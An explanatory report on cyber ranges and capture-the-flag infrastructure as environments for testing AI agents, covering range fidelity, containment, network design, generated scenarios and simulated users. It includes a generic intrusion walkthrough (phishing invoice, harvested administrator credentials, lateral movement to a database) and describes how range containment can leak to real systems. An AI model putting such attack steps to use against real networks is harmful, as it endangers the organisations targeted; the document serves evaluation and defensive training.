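# Cyber ranges and capture-the-flag infrastructure as models for testing AI agents realistically and safely

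## What are cyber ranges and capture-the-flag contests?

A cyber range is a purpose-built network of real, virtual or simulated machines in which people practise attacks and defences or measure how well they work. The word comes from the shooting range. Armed forces train network defenders on cyber ranges, universities teach and run experiments on them, and companies use them to try out security products. AI developers and government institutes now also use them to test AI agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a command line, and take many steps towards a goal. A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a related, smaller exercise in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, which the organisers accept as proof of the break-in.

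Building a copy of a network is expensive, but testers do it because the alternatives have drawbacks. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, places ranges between experiments on the live system and pure computer simulation. The report rules out the live system when testers cannot get reliable access to it, when nobody can accept the risk of damage, or when the system is too complex to instrument properly. *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, adds that nobody fully controls a network in daily use, so testers can seldom repeat an experiment on it.

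People use the term "cyber range" loosely. Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos (2019), in *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds*, found that some writers mean only a virtual environment while others include physical equipment, and that the term can refer to a university laboratory or a classified exercise facility. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page description from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes a simulated internet with stand-in web pages and e-mail. "Testbed" is a broader term for any controlled facility that supports repeatable experiments, in security or other fields. Many facilities are called both.

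Two properties of a range are important in the rest of this report. Fidelity is how closely the range matches the real system in the respects that matter to the test. Containment is the set of measures that stop actions in the range from affecting anything outside it.

### Simulation, emulation and real hardware

A simulation runs a simplified model of a system's behaviour. Simulations are attractive because one ordinary computer can model a great many machines. RINSE, which the University of Illinois built in 2006, models a wide-area network made up of hundreds of local networks. A game coordinator launches attacks, and each player protects one local network, for instance by adding filters that block hostile traffic. Davis and Magrath point out that RINSE covers few attacks, mainly worms and floods of traffic. Players cannot discover a way in that the programmers did not model.

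Emulation runs real software, including its real flaws, on stand-in hardware. At the University of Utah's Emulab, a researcher describes the network that an experiment needs. Emulab's software then reserves computers from a shared cluster, installs operating systems on them and sets programmable switches so that the cluster behaves like that network. Emulation needs a lot of hardware, so operators run several virtual machines (complete computers in software) on each physical computer. Davis and Magrath suggest about ten per physical computer as a reasonable balance, because crowded machines compete for resources and start to behave unlike real ones. Researchers using a cluster at Sandia National Laboratories ran far more, a million stripped-down Linux machines, to study real botnet software (the programs that control networks of hijacked computers) at roughly its natural scale.

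The third option is to use the actual equipment. The US National SCADA Test Bed, which tests the control systems of power grids and other industrial facilities, includes 61 miles of 138-kilovolt transmission line and seven substations. Little about it is artificial, but it is hard to rearrange for a different experiment, which Davis and Magrath count as its main weakness.

Most large ranges mix these methods. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (Ear, Remy and Xu, 2023) measures fidelity by the average ratio of simulation to emulation, which is easy to compute but ignores the question under test. For example, a range could emulate every desktop faithfully but simulate the one server whose flaw the attacker needs. After seven years of running experiments, the operators of DETER, a security testbed in California, arrived at a better rule, which is to let the experimenter choose high fidelity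 for the components of interest and simulation that uses fewer resources for the rest.

### The teams, and one attack from start to finish

Exercises divide people into teams named by colour. The red team attacks and the blue team defends. The white team writes the scenario, sets the scoring rules and referees, while the green team builds and runs the infrastructure. Smaller exercises merge the white and green teams, and Yamin and colleagues describe a white team that creates the environment. The Royal Military College of Canada ran its training network with about ten trainees defending some twenty virtual machines, alongside five attackers and three controllers. One full-time person maintained the network's seven physical computers.

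A range might copy the network of a small firm, with a mail server, three desktops, a file server and a customer database. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, separates the firm from a simulated internet. The white team puts a flag in the database and gives the red team a scope, which lists the permitted systems and actions. The scope covers the firm's whole network but not the computers that keep score.

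To gain entry, the attacker first emails a false invoice from a machine on the simulated internet to one of the firm's employees. The employee is a simulated user, a program that browses, writes email and opens files. When it opens the invoice, the file runs the attacker's code, which gives the attacker control of one desktop.

That desktop holds nothing of value, but an administrator once logged in to repair it, and the administrator's password is still in its memory. The attacker copies the password and uses it to log in to the file server. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. A backup script on the file server contains the database password. The attacker opens the database and reads the flag, which was the goal.

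A real intruder would probably also copy the customer records out of the firm's network. In the range, the copy travels through the firewall to the attacker's machine in the simulated internet and never leaves the range. Egress is traffic that leaves a network. The stolen copy is egress from the firm's network, but containment concerns egress from the range as a whole.

The blue team had chances to interrupt the attack. When an administrator's account logs in from an ordinary desktop, the login leaves a record, and a defender who reads it in time can lock the account. The green team also affects the result, though less visibly. If the mail server had crashed that morning, the invoice would never have arrived, and the referees would have learned nothing about anyone's skill from the red team's failure. Many tests save time by starting from an assumed breach, with the attacker already in control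 of a desktop. A CTF challenge may be even narrower, with only one flawed web server and a flag behind it.

### How the purpose changes what must be realistic

Ranges are used for training, exercises, tool testing and research, and each use requires different things from the copied network. Hwang and Bush distinguish training commanders, for whom the effect on the mission matters most, from training network defenders, for whom "the trail of bits matters most". They conclude that the two groups require fundamentally different ranges.

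Davis and Magrath describe two American exercises that show the difference. In the Cyber Storm exercises of 2006, 2008 and 2010, government and industry organisations spent four days responding to simulated attacks on energy, IT, transport and telecommunications. Cyber Storm tested policy and coordination, so a convincing report of an attack was enough. The Cyber Defence Exercise, which the National Security Agency has run for military academies since 2001, gives each blue team misconfigured hardware and software. The students have to repair it and keep mail, web and database services running under attack. The flaws must be real because the exercise teaches students to find them.

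A company testing an intrusion detector, by contrast, needs ordinary traffic. On a silent network, a detector that raised an alarm at everything would catch every attack and raise no false alarms. DETER's founders blamed unrepresentative traffic, along with poor models of networks and attacks, when promising defences failed outside the laboratory. Researchers also need to repeat experiments under the same conditions and keep their own monitoring tools from affecting the data. Ear and colleagues warn that a range's monitoring traffic can corrupt an experiment's control group.

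The attacker has to be realistic as well. Hwang and Bush argue that an assessment can only show whether a system is secure against a particular kind of threat, not whether it is secure in general. A red team of experienced testers with months of access beforehand can stand in for a state's hackers, and junior engineers who first see the system on the day can stand in for a nuisance attacker. Likewise, when the test is of the attacker, such as an AI agent, success on a range is evidence about networks defended as the range was, and weaker evidence about others.

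### One range for everybody, a federation, or many separate ranges

A cyber range that serves every purpose is expensive to build, but equipment sits idle if the range is built for only one. Hwang and Bush describe three architectures that handle this trade-off differently.

| Architecture | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One range serves all groups of users | The original plan for the US National Cyber Range, open to military, government, industry and universities |
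| Federated | Several ranges link up and combine their capabilities on demand | The National SCADA Test Bed, which joins laboratories at Idaho and Sandia |
| Ad hoc and distributed | Each community of users has its own specialised range | The training networks of individual military academies |

Davis and Magrath expected federation to spread because it costs less and lets each site specialise. They also warn that a range without a clear technical profile risks becoming very expensive or losing its focus, which is a reason not to build a single range for everybody. However, Hwang and Bush note that distributed ranges need secure, fast connections between sites, and each connection is another path that operators have to guard.

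### A short history

In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 75,000 computers within ten minutes. That October, the National Science Foundation gave $5.46 million to the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute for DETER, according to USC Viterbi's *USC/UCB ‘Mini-Internet’ Testbed Will Improve Defenses Against Net Attacks* (2003). The two institutions planned a closed "mini-Internet" of about 1,000 computers on which researchers could safely release worms and floods of traffic. The project's software grew out of Emulab. Over two decades, DETER served 389 research teams and helped teach more than 20,000 students, according to SPHERE, the testbed that succeeds it. SPHERE was open to beta users by December 2024, when USENIX (2024) published a description of it. A SPHERE poster (2026) lists exercises, workforce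 training and product evaluation as uses of the testbed, in addition to research.

The US National Cyber Range began as a military project, but USC Viterbi's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range* reports that DETER's co-director promised to apply the testbed's lessons to it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a range that software could configure, run and clean up with little manual work. Davis and Magrath record another motive, which was that America's adversaries could try their tools on real American networks with real users, while American teams practised on small, isolated ones. One estimate put the construction cost at $130 million.

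Accounts of the National Cyber Range's dates differ slightly. Davis and Magrath (2013) describe it as still under construction. Tamburello, who was the range's deputy director, writes in *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (2016) that it was developed from 2009 to 2012 and transferred from DARPA to the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center in October 2012. *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012), a news report from the month after the transfer, is consistent with his account and also mentions seven large experiments for Defense Department organisations.

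In Locked Shields, NATO's best-known cyber defence exercise, national blue teams defend networks against a red team. Much of the work happens before the attacks begin. Ear and colleagues report that the range has to run for more than 30 days to support a two-day exercise. Yamin and colleagues found that security exercises in general often take months to prepare and rehearse, while the event itself lasts a few hours or days.

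Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests developed alongside cyber ranges. In the finals of the most prestigious CTF, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, teams defend their own servers while attacking those of the other teams. On many public platforms, such as picoCTF and Root-Me, almost all the challenges put players in the attacker's role.

### Realism against containment

When DETER was announced in 2003, it was meant to be completely cut off from the internet. Its team later began to allow what it called "controlled internet access", because some experiments, on botnets or on the anonymity network Tor, depend on online services that would take a huge effort to reproduce convincingly inside a closed network. The change made those experiments more realistic, but it also made it possible for their attacks to escape onto the internet.

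PlanetLab, a research network of 1,143 machines at 545 sites when Davis and Magrath surveyed it, ran experiments over the live internet, at full scale and on real hardware. Davis and Magrath judged networks of this type risky for testing attacks because so little separates the test from the production network underneath.

Real software and real names raise the same difficulty less obviously. An operating system in a range may look for updates at its manufacturer's real address, and a copy of a company's network is more convincing if its machines use the company's real domain name. While the range is sealed, its own name servers answer requests for these names, so the requests don't reach the real systems. If someone opens or misconfigures a connection to the outside, the same command can reach the real company, and the attacker may see no difference on screen.

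## How does a range copy a company's network?

Range builders usually copy only the parts of a company's network that matter to the test. They divide the network into segments with firewalls between them, set up the machines' software and install shared services. Then they plant weaknesses, add clues that lead an attacker from one weakness to the next, and check that the intended attack works. The example here is a fictional wholesaler of bicycle parts with 40 machines in four segments.

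### Choosing the parts that matter

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent that already controls one office desktop can reach the wholesaler's payroll database. A test that starts with the attacker already inside is called an assumed breach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also used this approach in its ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), by AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem, explains that attackers have many ways to get a first foothold and that his team wanted to measure what they can do afterwards.

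The wholesaler has 3 machines in a segment that faces the internet, 26 in the offices, 7 in a server segment and 4 in an administration segment. For each part of the network, the tester decides whether to run the real software, use a simple stand-in or leave that part out.

| Segment | Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Website | Simulate | A scan should find it, but the attack does not go through it |
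| Public | Mail server | Emulate | Simulated users need working mail, and mailboxes can hold clues |
| Public | Remote-access gateway | Omit | The attacker starts inside |
| Office | 8 of the 24 desktops | Emulate | The attacker starts on one and can try to log in to the others |
| Office | The other 16 desktops | Simulate | They make the network look its real size in a scan |
| Office | 2 printers | Simulate | Only their presence matters |
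| Servers | Main directory server | Emulate | Every login in the firm depends on it |
| Servers | Spare directory server | Omit | It only matters when the main one fails |
| Servers | File server, stock server, payroll database | Emulate | The attack goes through all of them |
| Servers | Log server | Emulate | Its records show whether a defender could have noticed the attack |
| Servers | Backup server | Omit | A copy of the payroll data there would open another route |
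| Administration | Management server | Emulate | It is the last step before the database |
| Administration | 1 of the 2 technicians' workstations | Emulate | Technicians' logins come from here |
| Administration | The other workstation | Omit | It adds nothing new |
| Administration | Door-lock controller | Simulate | Nobody in this test tries to open the doors |

The range emulates 16 machines, simulates 20 and leaves out 4. One more virtual machine acts as the firewall. If each virtual machine needs 4 gigabytes of memory, a copy of the range takes 68 gigabytes, whereas emulating all 40 machines and the firewall would take 164. A tester running many copies at once would save 96 gigabytes on each.

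These simplifications limit what the test can show. An attacker can't log in to a simulated desktop, so a tester who wants to measure how well an agent searches a large network should emulate more desktops. Real intruders also look for backups, so an agent's failure on this range is no evidence that a firm with badly guarded backups is safe.

The wholesaler's layout is similar to that of the office network the Singapore Armed Forces used in a national exercise in 2025 (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). That network had 46 machines in four compartments, including 30 Windows desktops, 7 Windows servers and 4 Linux servers.

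Industrial equipment needs different treatment. Factories and power stations use programmable logic controllers, which are small computers that switch motors, valves and pumps. To test whether an attacker could open the wholesaler's warehouse doors, a range would need more than a stand-in that answers a scan. Ghanem mentioned emulating part of a controller so that testers can see whether an agent affects it. Builders can also plug a real device into an otherwise virtual network. *AgentCyTE* (2025) describes a scenario generator that accepts network sockets for physical equipment, so a range could use a real controller while a program simulates the machinery behind it. This keeps the controller's real flaws without putting a real pump at risk. Tung and colleagues did not test attacks on industrial systems, so the evidence on generated attacks doesn't cover them yet.

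### Segments, machine images and shared services

The builder gives each segment its own block of network addresses and writes rules for the firewall between segments. In the wholesaler's network, office desktops can connect to the file server and the stock server, but not to the administration segment. Only the management server can connect to the payroll database, and the two employees who run payroll work through that server.

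The builder next needs machine images, which are saved disks with an operating system and programs already installed. An image can be copied any number of times, so one is enough for all eight desktops, although scripts then have to give each desktop its own name, user and documents. If the real firm is a year behind on its updates, a freshly updated image will lack weaknesses that an intruder would find in the real network.

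The directory service, a central list of accounts and permissions, has to be running before the other machines can join it. It is usually Microsoft's Active Directory, and it lets an employee log in to any desktop with the same password. Giving each machine its own separate accounts would be easier, but it would make many common attacks impossible. In the Singapore exercise, the human red team wrote a scenario in which a criminal gang took over 28 machines by abusing normal features of Active Directory, without using any published software flaws. Applications are installed last and filled with data, because an empty stock database would look wrong to anyone who opened it.

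### Planting weaknesses and clues

In the wholesaler's network, every weakness comes from one hurried job. A technician recently moved the stock application to a new server, and the attacker can follow what the technician left behind:

1. The file server holds the technician's notes about the move. They give the name of the new stock server and mention a script that copies the stock figures every night.
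2. The script is in a folder that all staff can read, and it contains the password of the account that runs it. That account can log in to the stock server.
3. The technician used an administrator's account on the stock server, and its credentials are still in the server's memory.
4. The technician also opened the firewall between the stock server and the management server, and nobody closed it again. The administrator's account works on the management server, which can connect to the payroll database.

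These are all mistakes in how people set up or used the machines, but builders can also install programs with known flaws. Yamin and Katt (2022), in *Modeling and Executing Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios in Cyber Ranges*, describe a system at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) with a catalogue of more than 800 weaknesses, covering flawed programs and services as well as bad configurations such as weak passwords. The system logs in to running machines and installs the weaknesses, so organisers can make a range harder or easier without rebuilding it.

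A range also needs material that leads nowhere. Ghanem complained that CTF challenges rarely contain real red herrings, while an intruder in a company network has to explore a lot and may follow a series of weaknesses to a dead end. The wholesaler's file server might therefore hold expired passwords and notes about projects unrelated to the payroll.

### Checking that the attack works

Weaknesses that work on their own often fail as a chain. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that combines known weaknesses into three-step attacks across three segments. They started with 239 vulnerable set-ups. For each one, an AI agent had carried out the attack and recorded what the attack required and what it gave the attacker.

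The software rejected 21,949 of 23,789 proposed combinations because one attack did not meet the requirements of the next. For example, an attack that only lets the intruder read files cannot lead to one that requires running commands. Jiang and colleagues then deployed the remaining 1,840 ranges and tested each by having an AI agent attempt the whole attack with instructions for every step. Of these, 1,148 (62%) passed. In a combined network, a firewall may block the connection that an attack opens back to the intruder, or the compromised machine may lack a tool that the next step needs.

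A builder who checks each weakness separately would miss these failures, and testers would blame the attacker for failing at an impossible task. However, the checking agent had a one-hour limit, so some rejected ranges may have been solvable. The selection also favours attacks that an AI agent can finish, which is a problem if the ranges are meant to test what AI agents can do.

Builders also need to rule out attacks they did not intend. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) tests each barrier between segments by connecting from the permitted machine, which must succeed, and from a sample of other machines, which must fail. In the wholesaler's network, the stock server should reach the management server, but a desktop should not. While preparing the Singapore exercise, Tung and colleagues found unplanned open ports, default passwords and overly permissive firewall rules. If an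 AI agent had got in with a default password, the testers might have credited it with a long attack that it never carried out.

### Writing a range down as code

Builders who set up machines by hand cannot easily build the same range twice. Many therefore write the range down in a scenario description language, a format that both people and software can read. Garg, Boualouache and colleagues, in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, reviewed 107 publications and found two main families. Some builders use general data formats such as YAML, JSON and XML, and others use languages designed for ranges, such as CRACK and VSDL. Part of the wholesaler's network might look like this in an invented language based on YAML:

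```yaml
segments: [office, servers, admin]

machines:
  - name: desktop
    image: windows-11-sales
    segment: office
    copies: 8
  - name: stock-server
    image: windows-server-2022
    segment: servers
    weakness: admin-credentials-in-memory

firewall:
  default: deny
  allow:
    - office to stock-server
    - stock-server to management-server

checks:
  - stock-server reaches management-server
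  - desktop does not reach management-server
```

Software reads the file, makes eight copies of the desktop image and attaches them to the office segment. It creates the stock server and runs the script that leaves an administrator's credentials in its memory. The firewall blocks every connection that the file does not allow. The last two lines are tests that the software runs once the machines have started. The builder can get 20 desktops by changing one number. A colleague can rebuild the range from the same file and images.

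Some languages let software find mistakes before it deploys anything. VSDL's software translates a description into a set of logical conditions and checks whether any network could satisfy all of them (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025, *ARCeR*). This check catches contradictions, such as a machine that must be both reachable and unreachable.

A similar file can describe a pure simulation. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), an AI model writes YAML files for a network simulator called NASim. One line of such a file defines an attack on SSH, a common remote-login service. The attack works against Linux machines with probability 0.8, deducts one point and gives the attacker an ordinary user's access. No SSH software runs in the simulation, so a reader has to check what a scenario file produces before deciding how realistic the range is.

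These languages save more work in deployment than in design. According to *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026), most still require a person to design each scenario and choose its parts.

### What the NTNU test measured

Yamin and Katt's system at NTNU reads a scenario file in JSON and passes the network plan to OpenStack, private-cloud software that creates the virtual machines. Other programs then add the security weaknesses and can act as attackers, defenders and ordinary users.

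The system can first check the plan with Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from stated ones. For a national cyber security competition, Yamin and Katt designed a ten-machine network in three segments, with one machine connected to both the middle and internal segments. Datalog derived from these connections that an attacker could eventually reach all ten machines. Another query listed the reachable machines that had a particular flaw. Such queries catch attack paths that would not work as planned. But they rely on the designer's own entries about which weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so the system also tests the finished network with an automated attacker that scans the machines and tries the attacks.

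The system deployed nearly 400 machines in about 37 minutes for a university course with 84 students. The machines formed 20 separate networks of about 20 machines each, one for each of 19 teams and one for research. Yamin and Katt expect different speeds elsewhere, since the system ran on NTNU's cloud, which had 608 processors and 5.5 terabytes of memory for general use.

The 37 minutes also leave out most of the work, because they cover only copying a finished design. For the competition scenario, collecting the operating systems, vulnerable programs and configuration details took from a few hours to days. Uploading the images, writing the scenario file and running the dry run each took from minutes to hours. Yamin and Katt compare their measure to timing a dish by how long it cooks, without counting the time to gather the ingredients.

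Yamin and Katt checked realism much less thoroughly. After the competition, 17 players aged 16 to 25 gave the scenario an average of 2.47 out of 5 for realism. They rated it against other CTFs they had played, so the score does not measure how closely the network resembled a company's. The company was also invented, so there was no original network to compare it with. Yamin and Katt considered the score sufficient because their software had generated most of the scenario, which is a reason to accept a low score but not evidence of realism. They report no realism rating for the 400-machine range.

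### Hand-built and generated ranges

AI models can now write the scenario file as well. Lupinacci and colleagues built ARCeR, which turns a plain-language description into a file for CyRIS, an open-source range system. It uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, and looks up the format in 28 pages of CyRIS documentation. A checking program sends any errors back to the model, which tries again. On ten simple descriptions, the model alone produced no usable files, the model with the documentation produced six, and the full system produced all ten.

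Lupinacci and colleagues then gave ARCeR 20 harder descriptions, and it completed 18 within three attempts. The automatic check covers only the file's syntax, so experts compared the 18 results with the requests. They found errors in five, of which two were fairly serious, such as a missing attack or piece of malware, and three were minor. ARCeR also could not tell in advance when a request was impossible, such as one for a network layout that CyRIS did not support. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that ARCeR checks configuration and deployment, but not whether its ranges are realistic, cover relevant threats or train people well.

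ScenarioForge has stricter checks. An AI model proposes a scenario, and conventional software then checks every part against a catalogue of working components and rejects any part it cannot match. Acosta and colleagues published 226 scenarios with 867 steps, all of which passed their deployment checks. However, 457 of the steps depend on a program with a known flaw. For these, the automatic check confirms that the program is running and its files are in place, but does not carry out the attack, which is left to players or other software. RangeFactory's full attack is the stronger test of whether a range can be solved.

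AEGIS automates a different part of the work, planning attacks on a network that already exists. Users give it full access to every machine on the network. It lists the installed programs, searches the internet for published attacks on them and tries each one separately. It then looks for a sequence of attacks that leads to the goal, carrying them out on the network as it searches. Tung and colleagues report that experts had needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack scenarios for the three-day Singapore exercise, and that AEGIS reduced the work from months to days.

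They also tested whether defenders noticed a difference. Each of six blue teams faced two human-written scenarios and one by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. The 75 participants who gave usable answers rated the AEGIS scenarios almost the same as the human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The average differences were below 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.5 as the limit for calling the scenarios equivalent.

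AEGIS's attacks were much shorter than the human-written ones, compromising three or four machines per scenario rather than 11 and 28. Both human-written attacks also left something behind to keep access after a restart, which AEGIS's did not. The questionnaire result supports using AEGIS to train defenders, because it measured their experience of the exercise. It is weaker support for using such paths to test an AI agent, because an agent that can complete a four-machine attack may still fail at the longer ones that people write.

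Ghanem argued that a "coherent exploitation story" connecting the machines is very hard to produce unless somebody designs the whole range together. A generator typically combines weaknesses from a collection into different paths. A real network also contains context, such as a suspicious PDF on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works. In the wholesaler's network, the notes, the script, the leftover login and the open firewall make sense together because one person did one job badly. A generator could pick the same four weaknesses, but finding one would give the attacker no reason to expect the others.

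Ghanem was speaking from experience in early 2025 and reported no experiment comparing the two approaches. Generators have improved since. ScenarioForge, for example, can produce support tickets, chat exports and operations notes, and it checks that whatever a step requires, such as a password, is available by the time the attacker reaches that step. But a person who knows how companies work still has to judge whether anyone in such a firm would have written the password in a note.

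AISI has continued to use hand-built ranges, including some that the security company SpecterOps built. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a thank-you from AISI for that work. The company advertises ranges that have known solutions and are based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. Basing a scenario on a real intrusion is a sensible way to make it coherent, though the company's claim that its ranges are more realistic than other platforms is marketing.

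### Why AISI chose virtual machines

Most CTF challenges run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host computer. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so testers can run many at once. In the challenges that Ghanem described, a handful of containers share one flat network, in which every machine can see every other. An attacker can quickly scan the whole layout and has no reason to go through one machine to reach another.

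AISI could have kept its containers and added software that imitates firewalls between them. Ghanem said his team didn't do this because containers would still have made it hard to include operating systems other than Linux, and because the team wanted realistic network monitoring to see whether an agent would set off a defender's alarms. Leaving Windows out of a copy of a company's network is a serious omission, since 37 of the 46 machines in the Singapore exercise network ran it.

 

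AISI therefore uses powerful physical servers instead. Each server runs a hypervisor, software that hosts virtual machines, and the whole range runs inside it. The team can give each virtual machine almost any operating system, arrange the network as it likes and install unpatched commercial software fairly safely.

This approach costs more in hardware because every virtual machine runs a complete operating system. It also requires skills that CTF authors rarely need, such as managing Windows, configuring firewalls and installing monitoring tools. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges exist because the people with these skills are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably the right use of their time. Engineers also have to update the copy as the real systems change, and he noted that they would usually rather spend that time improving the security of the real ones.

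Containers are still a reasonable choice when the target runs on Linux and the tester needs many different ranges. They can also be divided among network segments, as in ScenarioForge, which places its containers in an emulated network with routers. The tester needs virtual machines for the wholesaler because the attack depends on Windows logins and Active Directory.

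## How does a range produce background traffic and users?

A newly built range has no activity because nobody works there. Its operators have to add background traffic, the ordinary email, web pages, file transfers and logins of a network in use. They also add simulated users. Poor imitations can mislead testers as badly as having no activity at all, and in the late 1990s they misled a research field.

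### What goes wrong on a silent network

Defer (2023) points out in *Generating realistic background traffic using GHOSTS framework* that defenders on a silent network spot every attack immediately, because the attacker's packets are the only ones. Repetitive traffic is not much better, because trainees learn its patterns after a few sessions and ignore everything that fits them.

Without users, the attacker loses opportunities too. A false invoice is useless if nobody opens it. In the copied bicycle-parts wholesaler, one planted weakness is that the stock server has an administrator's credentials in memory. Windows keeps them there while the login session lasts, and a restart clears them, so a person or a program has to log in again before each test. If an AI agent fails on a range without employees, the testers can't tell whether it could have got in by deceiving one.

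### Three ways to make traffic

The simplest method is to record traffic on a real network and replay it with a program such as TCPReplay, which resends the captured packets in the same order. The recording includes whatever was on the real network, even odd and malformed packets that no designer would think of adding. But the replayed traffic does not change in response to events in the range. If the attacker shuts down the mail server, the replay still includes messages to and from it. Recordings also contain private messages, and removing them leaves security tools with no content to inspect.

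A packet generator instead makes new traffic from a model of how often packets arrive, how large they are and which protocols they use. SWING, a research tool that Defer describes, measures how users, sessions, connections and network links behaved in recorded traffic, then produces similar traffic packet by packet. Generators can fill a fast connection with few resources. Braje (2016), in *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges*, reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a commercial generator, BreakingPoint, to add volume and variety to its own traffic.

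Generated packets often have implausible contents. Defer notes that load-testing tools commonly fill packets with random data or repeated bits. The packets' timing may also be too smooth. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) recorded an academic network over three terms and found bursty, irregular traffic, with one peak on the day before students' last chance to drop classes. A model of an average day would not include that peak. Generated packets also have no computer behind them, so an attacker has nothing to take over.

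The remaining method is to have programs use real applications. A program on a desktop opens the browser, types an address and clicks a link, and the browser produces the traffic, including by-products such as the name lookup before each page. The simulated user can also open a malicious attachment and infect its own machine. The drawback is the hardware required, since every simulated user needs a complete operating system. The simulated behaviour can also be unrealistic, with clicks at exact intervals or a working day without mistakes.

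Operators can combine the methods. In the wholesaler's range, the eight fully emulated desktops can run real applications, and a generator could supply some traffic for the 16 simulated ones. An attacker listening to the network would then see 24 busy desktops, though a trick to get a file opened could work on only eight of them.

### LARIAT

LARIAT, Lincoln Laboratory's traffic software, drives real applications. It reads the same machine-readable description of the network as a companion program, ALIVE, which builds the virtual machines, installs the software and creates accounts and mailboxes in bulk. Braje explains that when the two programs use separate descriptions, the simulated users have incorrect information about the network, and staff waste time fixing the differences.

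The range has no internet connection, so to give its users websites to visit, the laboratory copies the top pages of tens of thousands of sites, and some sites in depth, and serves them from its own machines. The copies are static, and staff have to refresh them from time to time. Nobody outside Google can copy Gmail's software, so the range uses Zimbra, an open-source mail system, instead. The traffic differs from Gmail's, but the user's actions are much the same.

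Components called actuators operate the applications. Most use programming hooks in office software, mail clients and browsers, which also report whether an action worked. For applications without hooks, an actuator named K0ALA analyses the screen image. It can, for example, find a browser's address bar, click on it and type. K0ALA works over a remote screen and keyboard connection, so an intruder who searches the desktop should find no sign of it.

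A separate language combines these actions into behaviour. For example, a model that searches the web for facts on a topic might be combined with one that writes a document to simulate an analyst. Defer reports that LARIAT comes with a profile based on traffic from a US military base, and that it chooses each action by how likely a user is to perform it at that time. If the mail server fails, a simulated user can switch to webmail. Each simulated user runs its own model because a central server could not direct hundreds of thousands of them.

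The laboratory can also generate hostile traffic. Its attack framework launches scripted intrusions, many of them from Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs. These intrusions help hide a human red team's activity and give defensive tools a base level of attacks to detect.

Simulated users also fail. One screen from LARIAT's control panel shows that 21 of the 39 users in a group had stopped responding and only 15 were running normally. Another time, successful website visits fell sharply halfway through a day's exercise, possibly because a web server was overloaded. An operator who missed such a failure would be running the exercise with far less background traffic than intended.

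### GHOSTS

Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018), in *GHOSTS in the Machine*, introduced a system for the same purpose from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GHOSTS is open source, so any range can use it. A client program runs on each desktop, and a central server manages the clients. Each client follows a timeline, a file that lists tasks, hours and pauses. For a sales clerk at the wholesaler, the timeline might contain these tasks:

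| Hours | Program | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:15 | Mail client | Read new messages and write to two colleagues |
| 09:15–12:00 | Browser | Look up products in the stock application, with pauses of one to six minutes |
| 12:00–12:45 | None | Lunch |
| 12:45–15:30 | Spreadsheet | Edit the week's orders and save them to the file server |
| 15:30–16:30 | Browser | Visit suppliers' sites and a news site |

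At 09:15 the client opens the desktop's own browser and goes to the first page. It uses the browser because Updyke and colleagues expected experienced players to detect simpler shortcuts, such as sending the web request directly. It then waits for the stated time and moves to the next task. A timeline can run its tasks in order, repeat them or pick them at random.

Meanwhile the client reports its results to the server and checks for new instructions. Organisers can use this connection to change the scenario. To make the clerk run a malicious script at 14:10, they send that desktop a new timeline, and the machine's records look as if somebody at the keyboard had run the script. The server also tracks what each simulated user could know at a given moment, so that nobody deletes a file before it exists. Ameeuw (2022) notes that clients can run without the server, but that operators then can't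 debug or control them.

According to the Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, a timeline given to a group applies to every machine in it. That saves work, but eight simulated clerks who open the same page at the same second would obviously be scripted, so the builder should vary the timing.

Updyke and colleagues used GHOSTS in three two-week exercises for US military cyber teams in 2017 and 2018. Their performance summary lists 100 simulated users and 1,652,958 operations over 34,579 user-hours, or about 48 per user per hour. Clients also sent 3.7 million messages to request instructions or return results, more than two for every operation. If those messages cross the network that the players monitor, they are a strong clue that the users are programs. Updyke and colleagues say that this control traffic must be hidden from the players.

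Participants rated the exercises as highly realistic, and those who rated realism higher also rated training value higher. However, only 22 of the 62 participants answered, and no group did the exercises without GHOSTS. People who enjoyed the two weeks may have given high marks for everything.

Builders must also decide how easily simulated users fall for phishing. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform for linking ranges, simulated users respond to phishing according to a profile, such as a basic or an advanced computer user, and trainers can change their behaviour during an exercise. Because these settings partly determine whether a phishing email succeeds, testers who report that an AI agent deceived, say, six of eight simulated employees should report the settings too.

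### One student's day

In his thesis, written for use with the Belgian Royal Military Academy's cyber range, Defer tried to base GHOSTS timelines on a real person. He recorded almost 500,000 packets of one student's traffic from 8 am to 11 pm on 21 April 2023.

Defer first had to separate the student's traffic from the traffic the laptop generated on its own by downloading updates and contacting its manufacturer. Raw packet counts mixed the two, so he counted the opening messages of encrypted web connections, which name the site, and found 129. He treated any gap of more than ten minutes as a break, because a 60-minute limit had merged periods of work with periods when the student was away.

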